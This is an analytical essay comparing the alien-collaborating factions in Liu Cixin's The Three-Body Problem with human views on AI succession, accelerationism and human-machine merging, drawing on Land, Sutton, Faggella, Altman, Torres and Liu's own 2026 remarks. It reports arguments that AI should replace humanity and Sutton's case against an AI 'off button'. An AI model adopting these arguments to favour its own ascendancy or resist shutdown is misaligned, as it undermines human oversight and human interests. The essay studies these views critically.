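# The Earth-Trisolaris Organization of The Three-Body Problem as an analogy for welcoming AI successors

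## The organization in the novel and the AI views it is compared with

The Earth-Trisolaris Organization (ETO) is a secret society in *The Three-Body Problem*, a science fiction novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. Its human members help an alien civilization take over the Earth. Some commentators compare them with people who would welcome artificial intelligence as humanity's successor, or who want to build AI as fast as possible. ETO members want different things from the aliens, and some kill over these differences, which complicates the comparison.

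ShanghaiTech University's *Lecture Review* (2023) dates the novel's serialization in the magazine *Science Fiction World* to May through December 2006. The novel came out as a book in 2008 and in Ken Liu's English translation in 2014. The Chinese book edition places the chapters on the Cultural Revolution well into the story. *Ecological Science Fiction with Chinese Characteristics* (Erney, 2021) recounts that Liu Cixin moved them there because the subject might be sensitive. The translation puts them back at the front, so English readers learn of the grievance before the conspiracy. The 2024 Netflix series, which calls the aliens San-Ti, replaces the factions with a single group of believers.

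### Ye Wenjie's invitation

Ye Wenjie is an astrophysicist. Red Guards, the young militants of Mao's Cultural Revolution, kill her father, a physics professor at Tsinghua University. One of the charges against him is that he added relativity to the introductory course. The authorities send Ye to Inner Mongolia, where work crews are felling an old forest, and there she reads *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides. Spraying crops had seemed normal to her, but she now thinks it is as destructive as the Cultural Revolution, and she wonders how many other normal acts are evil. She decides that humanity cannot reform itself, and that a moral awakening would need "a force outside the human race".

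The army later recruits her for Red Coast, a secret project that searches for extraterrestrial life. She discovers that the sun can amplify a radio signal and uses it, without permission, to broadcast a message. Eight years later an answer arrives from Trisolaris, a planet with three suns. The sender, a lone pacifist at a listening post, defies his government by warning her not to answer, because a second message would reveal Earth's location and bring an invasion. He later tells his ruler that he is tired of a world with nothing "except the fight for survival". Ye replies anyway because, she says, human civilization can no longer solve its own problems. Erney quotes her as writing, "Come here! I will help you conquer this world." She then kills two men at the base, including her husband, to protect the secret.

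Ye knows almost nothing about the beings she has invited. Decades later, an interrogator asks why she expected them to improve human society. She answers that anyone who can cross the distance between stars must have very advanced science, and that a society with such science "must also have more advanced moral standards". When the interrogator asks whether that conclusion is scientific, she has no reply. Suoranta (2017), who quotes the exchange at length in *The Cultural Revolution, Fanaticism and Rationality in Liu Cixin's The Three-Body Problem*, regards this inference as the one point on which Ye is definitely mistaken. The reading is fair, because she is guessing about strangers, whereas she based her low opinion of humanity on things she saw and thought about for years.

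For a while Ye has doubts about the invitation. After the Cultural Revolution she tracks down three of the women who killed her father and asks them to repent. Instead, they tell her that one of them lost an arm in the fighting, and that others went to remote villages and had nothing when they came back. "Then who will repent to us?" one of them asks. After the meeting, Ye has lost her last hope for society and no longer doubts the invitation.

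### Evans and the founding of the ETO

Mike Evans, the son of an American oil billionaire, became an environmentalist after witnessing an oil spill caused by his father's company. Ye meets him in northwest China, where he is planting trees to save an endangered kind of swallow. His doctrine, Pan-Species Communism, holds that all species are equal. Erney traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, which attacks speciesism, the habit of giving a being's interests less weight only because of its species. Erney considers Evans's version the most extreme conclusion of that argument. Three years later, the villagers are cutting the trees down. Evans has inherited his father's fortune and could pay them to stop, but he no longer sees the point, since rich countries destroy their wildlife too. Ye then tells him about Trisolaris.

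They do not speak again for years. Then Evans brings her to the *Judgment Day*, a ship in the Atlantic with a giant antenna. According to *Chapter 28 The Second Red Coast Base* in LitCharts' online study guide, he tells her that he has re-established contact and that an invasion fleet will arrive in 450 years. He introduces the first members of the ETO and asks her to be its commander, and she accepts.

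The figure of 450 years matches the novel's arithmetic. In a chapter that China Daily's *《三体》选读* (2015) reprints in Chinese and English, the ruler of Trisolaris, called the princeps, puts the voyage at 4.5 million Trisolaran hours. The same chapter equates 85,000 of these hours with about 8.6 Earth years, which makes the voyage roughly 455 years long. No member of the ETO will live to see the fleet, so their hopes are on behalf of somebody or something else.

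Evans founded the ETO, funds it and leads one of its factions, the Adventists. Ye is its commander-in-chief, and the members also regard her as their spiritual leader. She has less power than one would expect of a commander-in-chief, because Evans and his inner circle run most of the operations and control the antenna.

The organization recruits mainly among the highly educated. In a passage Suoranta quotes, it explains that ordinary people have thought less about the dark side of humanity and still feel "an overwhelming, instinctual identification with their own species". According to the study guide SuperSummary, it grows partly in the open because most governments consider it a ridiculous fringe movement. One of its recruiting tools is a virtual reality game called *Three Body*. Players try to work out the climate of a planet with three suns, which swings without warning between mild Stable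 Eras and catastrophic Chaotic Eras and has already wiped out about two hundred civilizations. The game depicts Trisolaris, and the ETO wants players who are fascinated by it and come to sympathize with its inhabitants.

### The founding plan and the three factions

The ETO's original plan was Ye's. She believed that human society could neither solve its own problems nor restrain its own madness, so she wanted the Trisolarans to come and "forcefully watch over us", and turn humanity into a new and better civilization. Under this plan, humanity survives as a ward of the Trisolarans. By the time of the main story, most members have abandoned it, and Ye tells her interrogator that she belongs to neither of the two big factions. Anyone who compares the ETO with a view about AI has to say whether they mean this plan or one of the three that replaced it.

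The Adventists think humanity is incurably evil, citing war, inequality and the destruction of nature, and they want the Trisolarans to wipe the species out. LitCharts describes the end of the human race as Evans's entire purpose in founding the organization. Not all members know the Adventists' goal. At a meeting of some 300 members in an abandoned chemical plant, an Israeli man named Raphael has to explain it to the others. He had given his dead son's kidney to a Palestinian girl as a gesture of peace, but the conflict went on as before and he lost all hope in human beings. The Adventists do not idealize the Trisolarans much, since they need them only to destroy humanity. They can expect nothing for themselves, because they and any children they have would die too.

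The Redemptionists are a religious movement. They call the Trisolarans "the Lord", treat messages from Trisolaris as scripture and want to save the Trisolarans from their suns. Their Chinese name, *zhengjiupai*, means something closer to "rescue faction" than the English name, which suggests people seeking redemption. They want to rescue the Trisolarans by solving the three-body problem, the problem in mechanics of predicting how three bodies move when each attracts the other two by gravity. With a solution, the Trisolarans could forecast their Chaotic Eras and stay on their own planet. If that fails, some Redemptionists would offer them a home on Earth.

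According to LitCharts, the Redemptionists also believe that humans can improve by learning from Trisolaris. In the passages that Suoranta cites from the novel, however, improving humanity is part of the founding plan, and worship and service set the Redemptionists apart. One person can hold both ideas, and Ye, who also says "Lord", is the clearest example. But a Redemptionist's first concern is the welfare of the Trisolarans. Believers themselves gain a purpose and a god and, in the hopeful version, a future in which both species live side by side.

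The Survivors are the third faction and have the smallest presence in the story. They expect the invasion to succeed, some fifteen or twenty generations on, and serve the Trisolarans hoping that the Earth's next masters will spare their descendants and give them a place under their rule. Most Survivors come from the lower social classes and from the East, especially China, unlike the professors and heirs in the rest of the organization. Suoranta finds that all the factions believe humans are inferior to the Trisolarans in technology or in morals and cannot improve by their own efforts. For the Survivors, believing in technological inferiority would be enough, without any theory of human wickedness.

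### The murder of Shen Yufei

The two main factions could not both succeed, as a murder in the novel shows. Shen Yufei is a physicist and a leading Redemptionist. With her support, her husband, the mathematical prodigy Wei Cheng, is making progress on the three-body problem. Pan Han, a biologist and prominent Adventist, murders her. According to LitCharts' *Chapter 21 Rebels of Earth*, he admits it at once at the meeting in the chemical plant and defends it by saying that the Trisolarans would never have come if Wei had found a solution.

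Pan's reasoning holds, given his aims. The Trisolarans are invading because their planet will eventually kill them. Without that danger, the fleet would have no reason to come, and the Adventists would lose the only force they know of that could end the human race. A Redemptionist who loves the Trisolarans is therefore a greater threat to Pan than the police are.

Ye makes Pan recite the founding plan in front of everyone and tells him that the Adventists want something else. Then one of her followers breaks his neck, and Ye announces that she trusts everyone else in the room is a Redemptionist. Nobody at the meeting points out that a solved three-body problem would also have kept away the reformers Ye had been waiting for since her days at Red Coast. Pan's crime served her plan, at least as far as getting the Trisolarans to Earth.

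Ye also objects to how the Adventists handle the Trisolaran messages, which Evans's ship receives. They have hidden the messages from the rest of the ETO and secretly sent their own replies. This keeps the Redemptionists from reading what they regard as scripture. Ye tried to build another station to contact Trisolaris independently, but by the time of her arrest Trisolaris had been silent for four years. She could not have the ship destroyed either, because the messages would have been lost with it. LitCharts' *The Three-Body Problem* quotes her telling her interrogator, "I started the fire, but I couldn't control how it burnt".

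### What the Trisolarans think of their helpers

The chapter that China Daily reprints shows the Trisolaran side. In it, the princeps holds an emergency meeting with his ministers, the consuls, just after they receive Ye's invitation. He is pleased with it for two reasons. The speed of the reply shows that Earth is in the nearest star system, and the reply came from "an Earth traitor". He reasons that if there is one traitor there are probably many, and that Trisolaris must exploit them "to the fullest". Nobody at the meeting proposes to reform humanity or to reward anyone.

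The Trisolarans at the meeting worry about the pace of human progress. Humans took more than a hundred thousand years to get from hunting to farming, but only two hundred to get from the industrial age to the atomic one. On Trisolaris, technology has always advanced at a steady or slowing rate. The princeps says that the Earth will be far ahead by the time the fleet arrives, and that the ships will be sailing to their own destruction. The helpers' job is therefore to hold human science back. The science consul proposes two ways to do this. The first is to play up the environmental damage that technology does until people fear and hate science. This fits the work of Pan Han's environmental branch on Earth, which was supposed to stage disasters and make humanity loathe itself. The second is to stage miracles that science cannot explain. If these continue long enough, the consul says, Trisolaris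 "may become a target of religious worship there", and unscientific thinking will spread among human intellectuals.

The Redemptionists' faith is thus something the Trisolaran government hoped to produce as a minor weapon. At the meeting, the military consul calls the schemes almost useless, and the princeps agrees that they will interfere only a little. One attendee objects to the miracles because they may require giving advanced technology to the human helpers, which would be "playing with fire". The princeps puts his real hopes in Project Sophon, which turns single protons into computers that can sabotage physics experiments on Earth and needs no human collaborators.

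The Trisolarans' last message to humanity in the novel is "You're bugs!", with no exception for the humans who support them. Ye has already said under questioning that the Trisolarans may not even see humans as savages, only as bugs. The only Trisolaran who shows concern for people on Earth is the pacifist who told her not to answer.

### Successionism, accelerationism and e/acc

Three terms for views about AI recur in the comparison. AI successionism is the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir and should take over, even if humans die out. Accelerationism is the view that technological and economic change should speed up, and only some accelerationists accept the end of humanity. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that took its name in 2022 and whose members want AI and markets to develop with few restraints.

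Accelerationism and e/acc are views about the speed and regulation of AI development, and they don't imply successionism, which is a view about who should inherit the world. Someone may want powerful AI soon because they expect it to cure diseases or make their country rich, and assume that people will still be around to benefit and still be in charge. They may badly underestimate the risk of extinction, but that is different from finding extinction acceptable. Successionism doesn't imply accelerationism either. A successionist who thinks that only some kinds of AI would deserve to inherit the Earth has a reason to go slowly, because rushing could hand it to the wrong kind.

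## Who has used the comparison, and what Liu Cixin says about AI

Hardly anyone seems to have compared successionists or accelerationists to the ETO in print, though a critic could use the comparison to call them traitors, whether or not the charge fits. No prominent text in English or Chinese appears to match the novel's three factions with views about AI, and no named writer appears to have published the simpler claim that a particular successionist, accelerationist or AI company resembles the ETO or Ye Wenjie. People may well make the comparison in posts and comments, since the likeness is easy to see. But a passing remark rarely makes clear which faction the speaker means, and without that it is hard to tell whether the remark is an argument, a joke or an insult.

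### The nearest cases

The closest thing to a documented case comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. In an online discussion of the Netflix series, one member mentioned having brought up Liu's trilogy in a reply to Matthew Barnett. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett writes that he disagrees with most effective altruists about whether to speed up or slow down AI, and complains that slowing it down has become a "sacred" value among them. The member didn't indicate which part of the story the reply used. The trilogy also contains a theory of why civilizations hide from one another, a doomed space fleet and several flawed plans for defending the Earth, so it would be a guess to count this as a use of the ETO.

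The rest of that discussion was about whether the series could help participants talk to friends, family and students about extinction risk, planning four centuries ahead and empathy between species. The Trisolarans are useful for that purpose because they too may die out, and the humans who help them are a side issue. Two psychologists had earlier taken the novel more literally. After reading it in 2015, they gave a talk at the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico about the dangers of repeating Ye's mistake by sending messages to extraterrestrials.

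One can also read the ETO as a group of intellectuals whose environmental concern has turned them against their own species. On this reading, it most resembles people who think the planet would be better off without us. Its campaign against science follows from that outlook, and accelerationists would be among its targets.

### Other borrowings from science fiction

The trilogy is well known in China, so unfamiliarity can't explain why so few uses of the comparison are on record there. Zhang (2024), in *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival*, describes how Chinese internet users draw on its plot, characters and theories to argue about politics and international relations. Many of them take an authoritarian and misogynistic lesson from it. They associate morality and democracy with women and destruction, and reason and autocracy with men and survival. Zhang writes about politics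 among humans, but this reasoning could easily be extended to AI by accusing anyone who cares about the interests of machines of a morality that will get everyone killed.

Wu Zhongliang (2024), a researcher at the China Earthquake Administration, connects the novel with AI in *"三体文明"的两个特点及其对科学发展的启示* ("Two features of Trisolaran civilization and their lessons for the development of science"). Trisolarans communicate without language, so their thoughts are transparent to each other. Wu argues that this is logically connected with the advanced technology they achieved on a terrible planet. He thinks both features might develop by themselves with the help of some form of AI. Wu is interested in what human scientists can learn from the Trisolarans, and he sees AI as the means of becoming more like them.

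A Chinese article on accelerationism would be a more natural place for the ETO to appear. In *加速主義* ("Accelerationism"), Ji Weidong (2026), a legal scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, traces the movement from the philosopher Nick Land to e/acc, which he says idealizes artificial general intelligence as a kind of Nietzschean superman. He also mentions Land's horror fiction, which deals with the puzzle of why we have found no alien civilizations. He opens with Roger Zelazny's 1967 science fiction novel *Lord of Light*, where a group called the Accelerationists first appeared. In the novel, a ruling class has set itself up as gods and keeps advanced technology from everyone else. The Accelerationists rebel on behalf of ordinary people and want to share the technology with them, which is nearly the reverse of what the ETO does.

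English-speaking debaters have their own names for the camps. *E/acc and the political compass of AI war*, a long post from late 2023 on the discussion site The Motte, sorts the camps by how much they want to speed up technology and how far they would let individuals lose power. E/acc gets a corner of the chart. Outside it, the post lists some "successor species builders", including the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber, and one commenter replies that he or she probably belongs with them. The post doesn't call the builders Adventists or Redemptionists, or give them any other name from fiction, though it would have been an obvious place to do so. Their opponents do have a fictional name. A commenter who wants AI shut down identifies as a "Butlerian Jihadi", after the war against thinking machines in the history of Frank Herbert's *Dune*. People choose this label for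 themselves, which may be why it has caught on, while few seem likely to call themselves Adventists.

Another, simpler reason may be that viewers who know the story only from the Netflix series have never heard of Adventists or Redemptionists, because the series has no factions.

### Liu's affection for AI

Liu Cixin has spoken about AI at some length, most recently in October 2026, twenty years after the novel's serialization. Chen Yuanyuan (2026) interviewed him for the newspaper *People's Daily* during the Galaxy Awards, a Chinese science fiction prize. The Chinese text appeared as *《三体》发表20年，人民日报对话刘慈欣* on 10 October, and an edited English version, People's Daily's *A conversation with Liu Cixin* (2026), followed on 22 October.

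Most people, Liu says there, worry about whether AI will replace or conquer humanity. He calls his own attitude "somewhat unconventional", because he has "a strong affection for AI". The Chinese wording is blunter, roughly that he loves it. His reason is that humans have limits that AI could break through. Evolution fitted us to survive in the wilderness, not in space, and with our present abilities human civilization will never spread from the Earth into the universe. He calls AI a "catalyst" for humanity's greatest ambitions in the English version, and goes further in the Chinese, where he says that humanity may in the end have to rely on AI to achieve them. In the remark that made the headlines, he says that AI points to the future of Earth's civilization, and that this future "may not belong to humans, but it is still meaningful", as Chen Xi (2026) words it in *AI points to the future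 of Earth's civilization*, a report for the newspaper *Global Times*.

Liu says that a future without humans in charge could have meaning. This falls short of successionism, because he doesn't say that AI has a right to that future or that people ought to make way for it. Similarly, parents can take comfort in the thought that their children will carry on after them without wanting to die any sooner. But Liu goes further than the many accelerationists who assume humans will still be in charge.

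Liu sounds less resigned about humanity's future in the rest of the interview. When Chen Yuanyuan asks about the singularity, the point at which AI rapidly overtakes human intelligence and changes society beyond imagining, he replies that the idea may be too simple, and that even if AI advances that fast, humanity still has "many cards to play" and can take precautions. He thinks it more likely that brain-computer interfaces will improve alongside AI and that people and machines will merge. The Chinese text also includes his answer, missing from the English version, on whether AI will replace humanities graduates. He expects the humanities to become more important, because once AI does most of the work, only they can help us understand what makes our lives worth living, which implies that people will still be around.

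He also wants humans to go to Mars, the asteroid belt and the moons of Jupiter. According to Chen Xi, he considers unmanned probes insufficient because the arrival of human beings has philosophical and social significance. This fits poorly with his case for AI. If the goal is for Earth's civilization to reach the stars, a probe carrying an AI would be enough, and it would cost much less to send.

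In Chen Xi's report, Liu also calls AI a philosophical "other", like aliens in the universe, a point the English interview leaves out. He says that if AI passes the singularity while humans stay as they are, AI itself becomes the alien, and the first question is survival. Liu thus comes close to likening AI to the Trisolarans, which is half of the comparison with the ETO. He doesn't make the other half, which likens the people who welcome AI to the people who welcome the Trisolarans. Doing so would be awkward for him, since he had just declared his love for AI.

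### The panel in March 2026

Liu had been gloomier six months earlier, on 28 March, in a panel with the investor Mi Lei, the astrophysicist Zhang Shuangnan and Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360. A journal printed the discussion as *现实的引力与想象的边界* ("The pull of reality and the limits of imagination", 2026). Mi asked him whether handing mental work to AI is evolution or degeneration. Liu answered that people begin by giving away repetitive and unimportant tasks, then more important decisions, until AI runs most of society. He called this a road of no return. He said AI might give the power back if we asked for it, but by then we might not want it or know how to use it. It would hardly matter whether we called the process evolution, he said, because the world would be out of our control and the subject of civilization would have changed.

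He foresees roughly the same outcome in both conversations, which makes the change in his tone more striking. In March he describes it as something that happens to people who were not paying attention, but by October he describes it as a future with meaning.

Liu contradicts himself on whether humans can merge with AI. When Mi suggested on the March panel that carbon and silicon would evolve together, Liu said this might be something humans tell themselves for comfort. He compared AI to an express train that never stops. It would pass too quickly for us to climb aboard and keep getting farther away, so adding a small human part to it would make little difference. He also thought brain-computer interfaces were still largely science fiction, because we know so little about how the brain produces memory and consciousness. By October, he thought merging was the likelier outcome and expected the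 interfaces to advance quickly. He had given an argument for his March position, but he supported the October one mainly with a proverb about joining what you cannot beat.

The panel also helps to explain the affection. Liu cited H. G. Wells for the view that humanity will either spread across the universe or perish. Together with his claim in October that humans cannot spread across the universe with the abilities they have, this makes AI seem like the only way for anything from Earth to last. Even before the panel, Yang and Zhu (2024) reported in *Sci-fi author finds productive forces a 'shocking leap'* that he already had doubts about AI but believed that the right choices could bring in a new era.

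The ETO could have come up at two points in the discussion, but no one mentions it in the printed version, including Liu, who invented it. First, Zhou cited Elon Musk as believing that humans will sooner or later evolve into AI, so it is better to push than to resist. Later, Mi asked Liu how he would write *The Three-Body Problem* if he added powerful AI to it. Liu replied that a better example among his works was *The Wandering Earth*, in which humanity pushes the whole planet out of the solar system to escape a disaster. If he wrote it now, he said, people could upload their minds instead, and all of humanity would fit in one small machine.

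### What Liu's view says about the novel

Liu can accept AI as an heir and still regard the arrival of the Trisolarans as a disaster. In the October interview, he observes that 2026 is the year in the story when humanity is most bewildered and afraid, and he calls it fortunate that reality has spared us "such a civilizational catastrophe". He also says that his basic worldview hasn't changed in twenty years, but his ease with a future that belongs to someone else isn't enough to show that he sympathizes with the ETO.

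Liu's reasons also differ from Ye's. She invites the Trisolarans because she has lost faith in human morals. Liu complains that humans are not strong or clever enough to leave the Earth, but he never suggests they deserve to lose it. He also describes AI as the future of Earth's own civilization, whereas the Trisolarans already have a civilization and need only the planet. Someone who shares his view of AI can consistently think Ye made a dreadful mistake.

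Liu's comments on Ye's motives suggest that he chose them to serve the plot more than to express a conviction. In Okuma (2021), *Interview with Liu Cixin*, he says he chose the Cultural Revolution as the background after searching modern Chinese history for something that could completely disillusion a person with humanity. The story needs someone who will answer the aliens despite a clear warning, and an ordinary grievance would not have been enough. Her despair is convincing because he worked so hard to find a cause for it, which tells us little about whether he shares it.

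Liu talks about the novel's darkness in a similar way in the October interview. He says he included the darker themes to grip his readers, who now take them for real laws of how civilizations behave. If he could go back, he might hesitate to include them. With so many readers, he sometimes feels he has "lit a fire that now burns beyond my control". Ye tells her interrogator almost the same thing about the ETO, and the Chinese text of the interview puts the phrase in quotation marks, so he probably borrowed it from her on purpose. He is talking about his readers, though, not about AI.

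## Which AI views each faction resembles

No published source appears to make the comparisons below. They compare arguments, so a view's resemblance to a faction implies nothing about how the people who hold it behave.

### The Adventists and Nick Land

The philosopher Nick Land comes closest to the Adventists because he accepts human extinction and at times seems to welcome it. His most quoted line is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", which d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* dates to 1994. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* explains the reasoning behind it. Land thinks capitalism is already an artificial intelligence that nobody can contain. It processes information through financial markets, corporate plans and engineering methods, and for now it runs on human brains. People built this system to serve their own purposes, but it now pursues growth and intelligence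 for their own sake, and it replaces people wherever machines are cheaper, more powerful or more obedient. When the Palladium writer said the system had to keep serving humans, Land called this "monkey" socialism and a futile drag on progress.

Land describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself "entirely from its enemy's resources", as quoted in an essay republished by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In the novel, Evans uses an oil fortune to help the invaders, which fits this description well.

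The two men also arrived at their views in similar ways. Lê (2026) argues in *The no-human future* that Land has always wanted to attack human narcissism, our habit of treating the universe as if it revolved around us. Around 1988, Land thought the best way to do this was a revolution against capitalism. By 1993 he was turning to capitalism's own technology, which he came to see as more destructive than any human rebel could be. Evans similarly moves from planting trees to serving a power that can do more than he can.

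But Evans thinks humans deserve to die for what they have done to other species. Land accuses humanity of vanity, and thinks it will disappear because something more intelligent is outcompeting it, however well it behaves. If people stopped destroying nature, that would defeat Evans's argument but not Land's.

The Adventists and Land also differ about what is left to do. The Adventists hide messages and commit murder because the Trisolarans might not come. Land thinks the process is too far along to stop, and in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* he predicts that people will be too slow even to deal with the question coherently. His view gives nobody a reason to help. The Palladium writer makes this objection, arguing that if the gods have a plan you can't affect, it may not be your problem, and adds that people who call the outcome inevitable are often trying to demoralize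 their opponents.

### Page, Sutton and the charge of speciesism

Larry Page, the cofounder of Google, has invoked speciesism, the concept on which Evans builds his doctrine. At a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015, Page argued that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, as the physicist Max Tegmark recalls in his book *Life 3.0*, which Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* cites. When Musk disagreed, Page accused him of speciesism. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Page has also reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from AI as "sentimental nonsense". All of these accounts are second-hand.

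Evans makes the accusation of speciesism on behalf of swallows and other animals that humans are killing now, while Page made it on behalf of digital minds that didn't exist yet. The accusation alone doesn't justify ending humanity, because even if species makes no difference to how much a being's interests count, human interests still count, and billions of people want to go on living. Evans therefore adds the premise that humans are guilty, and Page adds that what comes after them is better.

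Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by reward, thinks intelligent machines are inevitable in the near term. He accepts that they "could displace us from existence", but says that "we should not resist succession". This doesn't alarm him much, because he regards the machines as our offspring, "ourselves in more potent form". In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. The interviewer then asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, and Sutton replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". He told Jacobin that humanity's understanding, intelligence and consciousness can go on "without meat humans".

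The comparison of AIs to children dates back to at least 1987, when the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that we could take pride in machines that called themselves our descendants (Wright, 2026, *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*). The comparison works better as an argument against the off button than as a defence of extinction, because parents who would never want an off button for their children would still try to stop them from killing everyone else.

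Evans wants to be rid of humanity, so an asteroid that spared the other species would serve his purpose as well as the Trisolarans would. Sutton wants something of humanity to last, so for him the asteroid would be a disaster, and so would a machine that killed everyone without understanding anything.

### The Redemptionists and the worthy successor

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, argues that the goal of building advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", an AI so valuable that humans should want it to replace them. Like the Redemptionists, he thinks the most important beings in our future are not human. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel, who describes the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), met people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI,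 and from think tanks that help shape US policy on AI. She could name only the keynote speakers, because the guests knew others consider their views taboo.

Faggella compares consciousness, the capacity for experience and moral value, to a flame. He says it may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is the torch that carries it for now but may not be the best carrier. He suggests that if AI could spread the flame much further, and produce kinds of bliss and value that we can't imagine, we should let it. He thinks it would be silly to preserve the species as it is and tie our moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes".

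Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, objected at the symposium: "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" He insisted that this was an option. Faggella told him he was brave to come, since this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

Carson's objection is a good one as far as human interests go, since people gain nothing by stepping aside if they can have the benefits of AI and stay in charge. But Faggella's argument doesn't depend on what people gain. If the aim is to have as much consciousness and value in the universe as possible, a tool that feels nothing adds none of its own, however useful it is. He and Carson disagree about whether humans have a duty to pursue that aim. Samuel sides with Carson, arguing that value is always value to someone and that "we're valuable to us".

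The idea of a "worthy" successor resembles the Redemptionists' view, except that it implies some AIs would be unworthy. In *Joscha Bach*, one of a series of interviews on the subject, Faggella asks which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future", and by his own argument an AI without consciousness would put the flame out. The blogger Scott Alexander gives similar conditions in *Should The Future Be Human?* He is more willing to accept AIs as successors if they are conscious, are distinct individuals rather than one hive mind, and care about things like art and philosophy. He points out that an AI would develop some of these interests whatever its goal. One that only wanted to make paperclips would still study physics to build better paperclip machines, but it might never make music.

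The Redemptionists set no conditions, and some radio messages and a recruiting game are enough for them. If they had applied Alexander's tests, they might have hesitated at the last one, because the pacifist complained about life on Trisolaris.

Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded e/acc, is nearer to the Redemptionists in tone. He calls it a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's tendency toward more intelligent systems, and writes that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". But his faith is in a process that doesn't need rescuing, whereas the Redemptionists pity the Trisolarans as well as worshipping them. Their pity resembles the concern of people who worry that AI systems might suffer, though most people can worry about that without wanting to hand over the world to AI.

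### The Survivors and the merge

The Survivors assume that the Trisolarans will win and try to secure a place under them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reasoned similarly about AI in 2017. In a passage quoted in the essay that the Foundation for American Innovation republished, he wrote that the merging of humans and machines has already begun and "probably cannot be stopped". He thought we could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it successfully. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and loads its main software. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports that Musk, too, has said people must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI.

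The Survivors, though, are working for distant descendants, while most people who hope to merge with AI hope to do it themselves. Altman, for example, has signed up with a company that would digitize his brain after his death. The Survivors would also remain human subjects of an alien government, whereas a person who merged successfully would belong to the new ruling power. Most Survivors are poor, while some of the best-known advocates of merging run the companies building the AI.

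In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, treats these hopes as a form of human extinction. Torres distinguishes two ways humanity could give way to something else. In the first, which Torres calls AI successionism, people build autonomous AIs from scratch, and these displace us like an invasive species on an island. In the second, humans become the new beings by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. People who want the second often strongly object to the first. Torres thinks journalists who write only about AI successionism make it seem like the only kind of extinction being proposed, and predicts that the two camps will increasingly argue in public over which kind is best.

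Some in the second camp expect ordinary humans to live alongside the transformed ones. Torres finds this "totally implausible" because ordinary humans would no longer matter to science, the economy or politics, but would still use resources that the new beings could use for other things. This argument assumes that the new beings would keep only what was useful to them. Humans don't always behave that way. They look after old people and set aside land for wildlife. But, as Evans would point out, they have also wiped out many species that were merely in the way.

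Torres's doubt also applies to helpers who stay human. Their past help would have no value once the job was done, so they would have to rely on gratitude, which the Trisolarans don't show to anyone in the ETO. Merging looks safer because it doesn't depend on gratitude, but it requires that an uploaded mind really be the same person and that the machines have some reason to include it. On the March panel, Liu Cixin doubted that they would have a reason.

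Merging would not save everybody either. A biologist at Faggella's symposium wanted to ask AI for the best way to combine it with humans and then "take it off the leash". He added that only a select group of people would make it through. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans*, accuses many technology executives of wanting a world where robots run everything and a handful of humans, themselves included, live in luxury. He offers little evidence for this accusation, but a successful Survivor would live in such a world.

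AI companies also often justify building a dangerous technology by saying that a rival will build it if they don't. Wright observes that companies making this argument assume superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does. The Survivors assume the same about the invasion. But they side with the invaders, while a company that wants to beat China to superintelligence is siding with one group of humans against another.

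### Ye's founding plan

Ye's original plan, in which a superior power would watch over humanity and improve it, may have more sympathizers today than any of the factions. The Palladium writer met an executive at a powerful AI company who was pessimistic about how humans organize themselves and hoped that progress in AI would solve social problems. A startup founder who claimed to side with humans against machines told the same writer that he had put algorithms in charge of key decisions because human politicians and judges are corruptible.

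A more ambitious version appears in *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a course called Plan A. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) strongly disapproves of it, describing it as a future in which people willingly hand all power to "virtuous" superintelligent AIs. Alexander, who helped to set out Plan A, thinks banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". On Torres's account, Plan A would also leave humanity in something like a childhood, with the AIs as its guardians.

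Its supporters are much more careful than Ye, who assumed that an advanced civilization would be a moral one. They want to give scientists time to solve the alignment problem, which means making sure that AI has the goals its makers intend, before anyone hands over anything.

### People who fit none of them

Many accelerationists don't resemble any ETO faction. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen writes that the "techno-capital machine", his term for technology and markets driving each other on, "may be the most pro-human thing there is". He adds, "All the machines work for us". He lists e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", but he believes their program will improve people's lives, and he doesn't share the ETO's low opinion of humanity.

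The essay republished by the Foundation for American Innovation suggests that most people who call themselves e/acc are like Andreessen in this respect, and use the label to express optimism that AI will be a tool for humanity. The movement's founders, by contrast, hold that the laws of thermodynamics pull every advanced civilization toward superhuman AI, so we can either speed up the creation of our successor species or freeze technology and collapse. The Palladium writer also finds e/acc supporters mostly unclear about extinction, and thinks many of them don't take superhuman AI seriously and use it as a political symbol.

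Oddly, Andreessen and Carson both want AI to serve people. Carson calls this an option that people could fail to choose, while Andreessen writes as if it were already settled. Land's claim that a system built to serve human purposes will escape them is a serious challenge to Andreessen's confidence. An accelerationist who ignores it may unintentionally help bring about the outcome the Adventists hope for.

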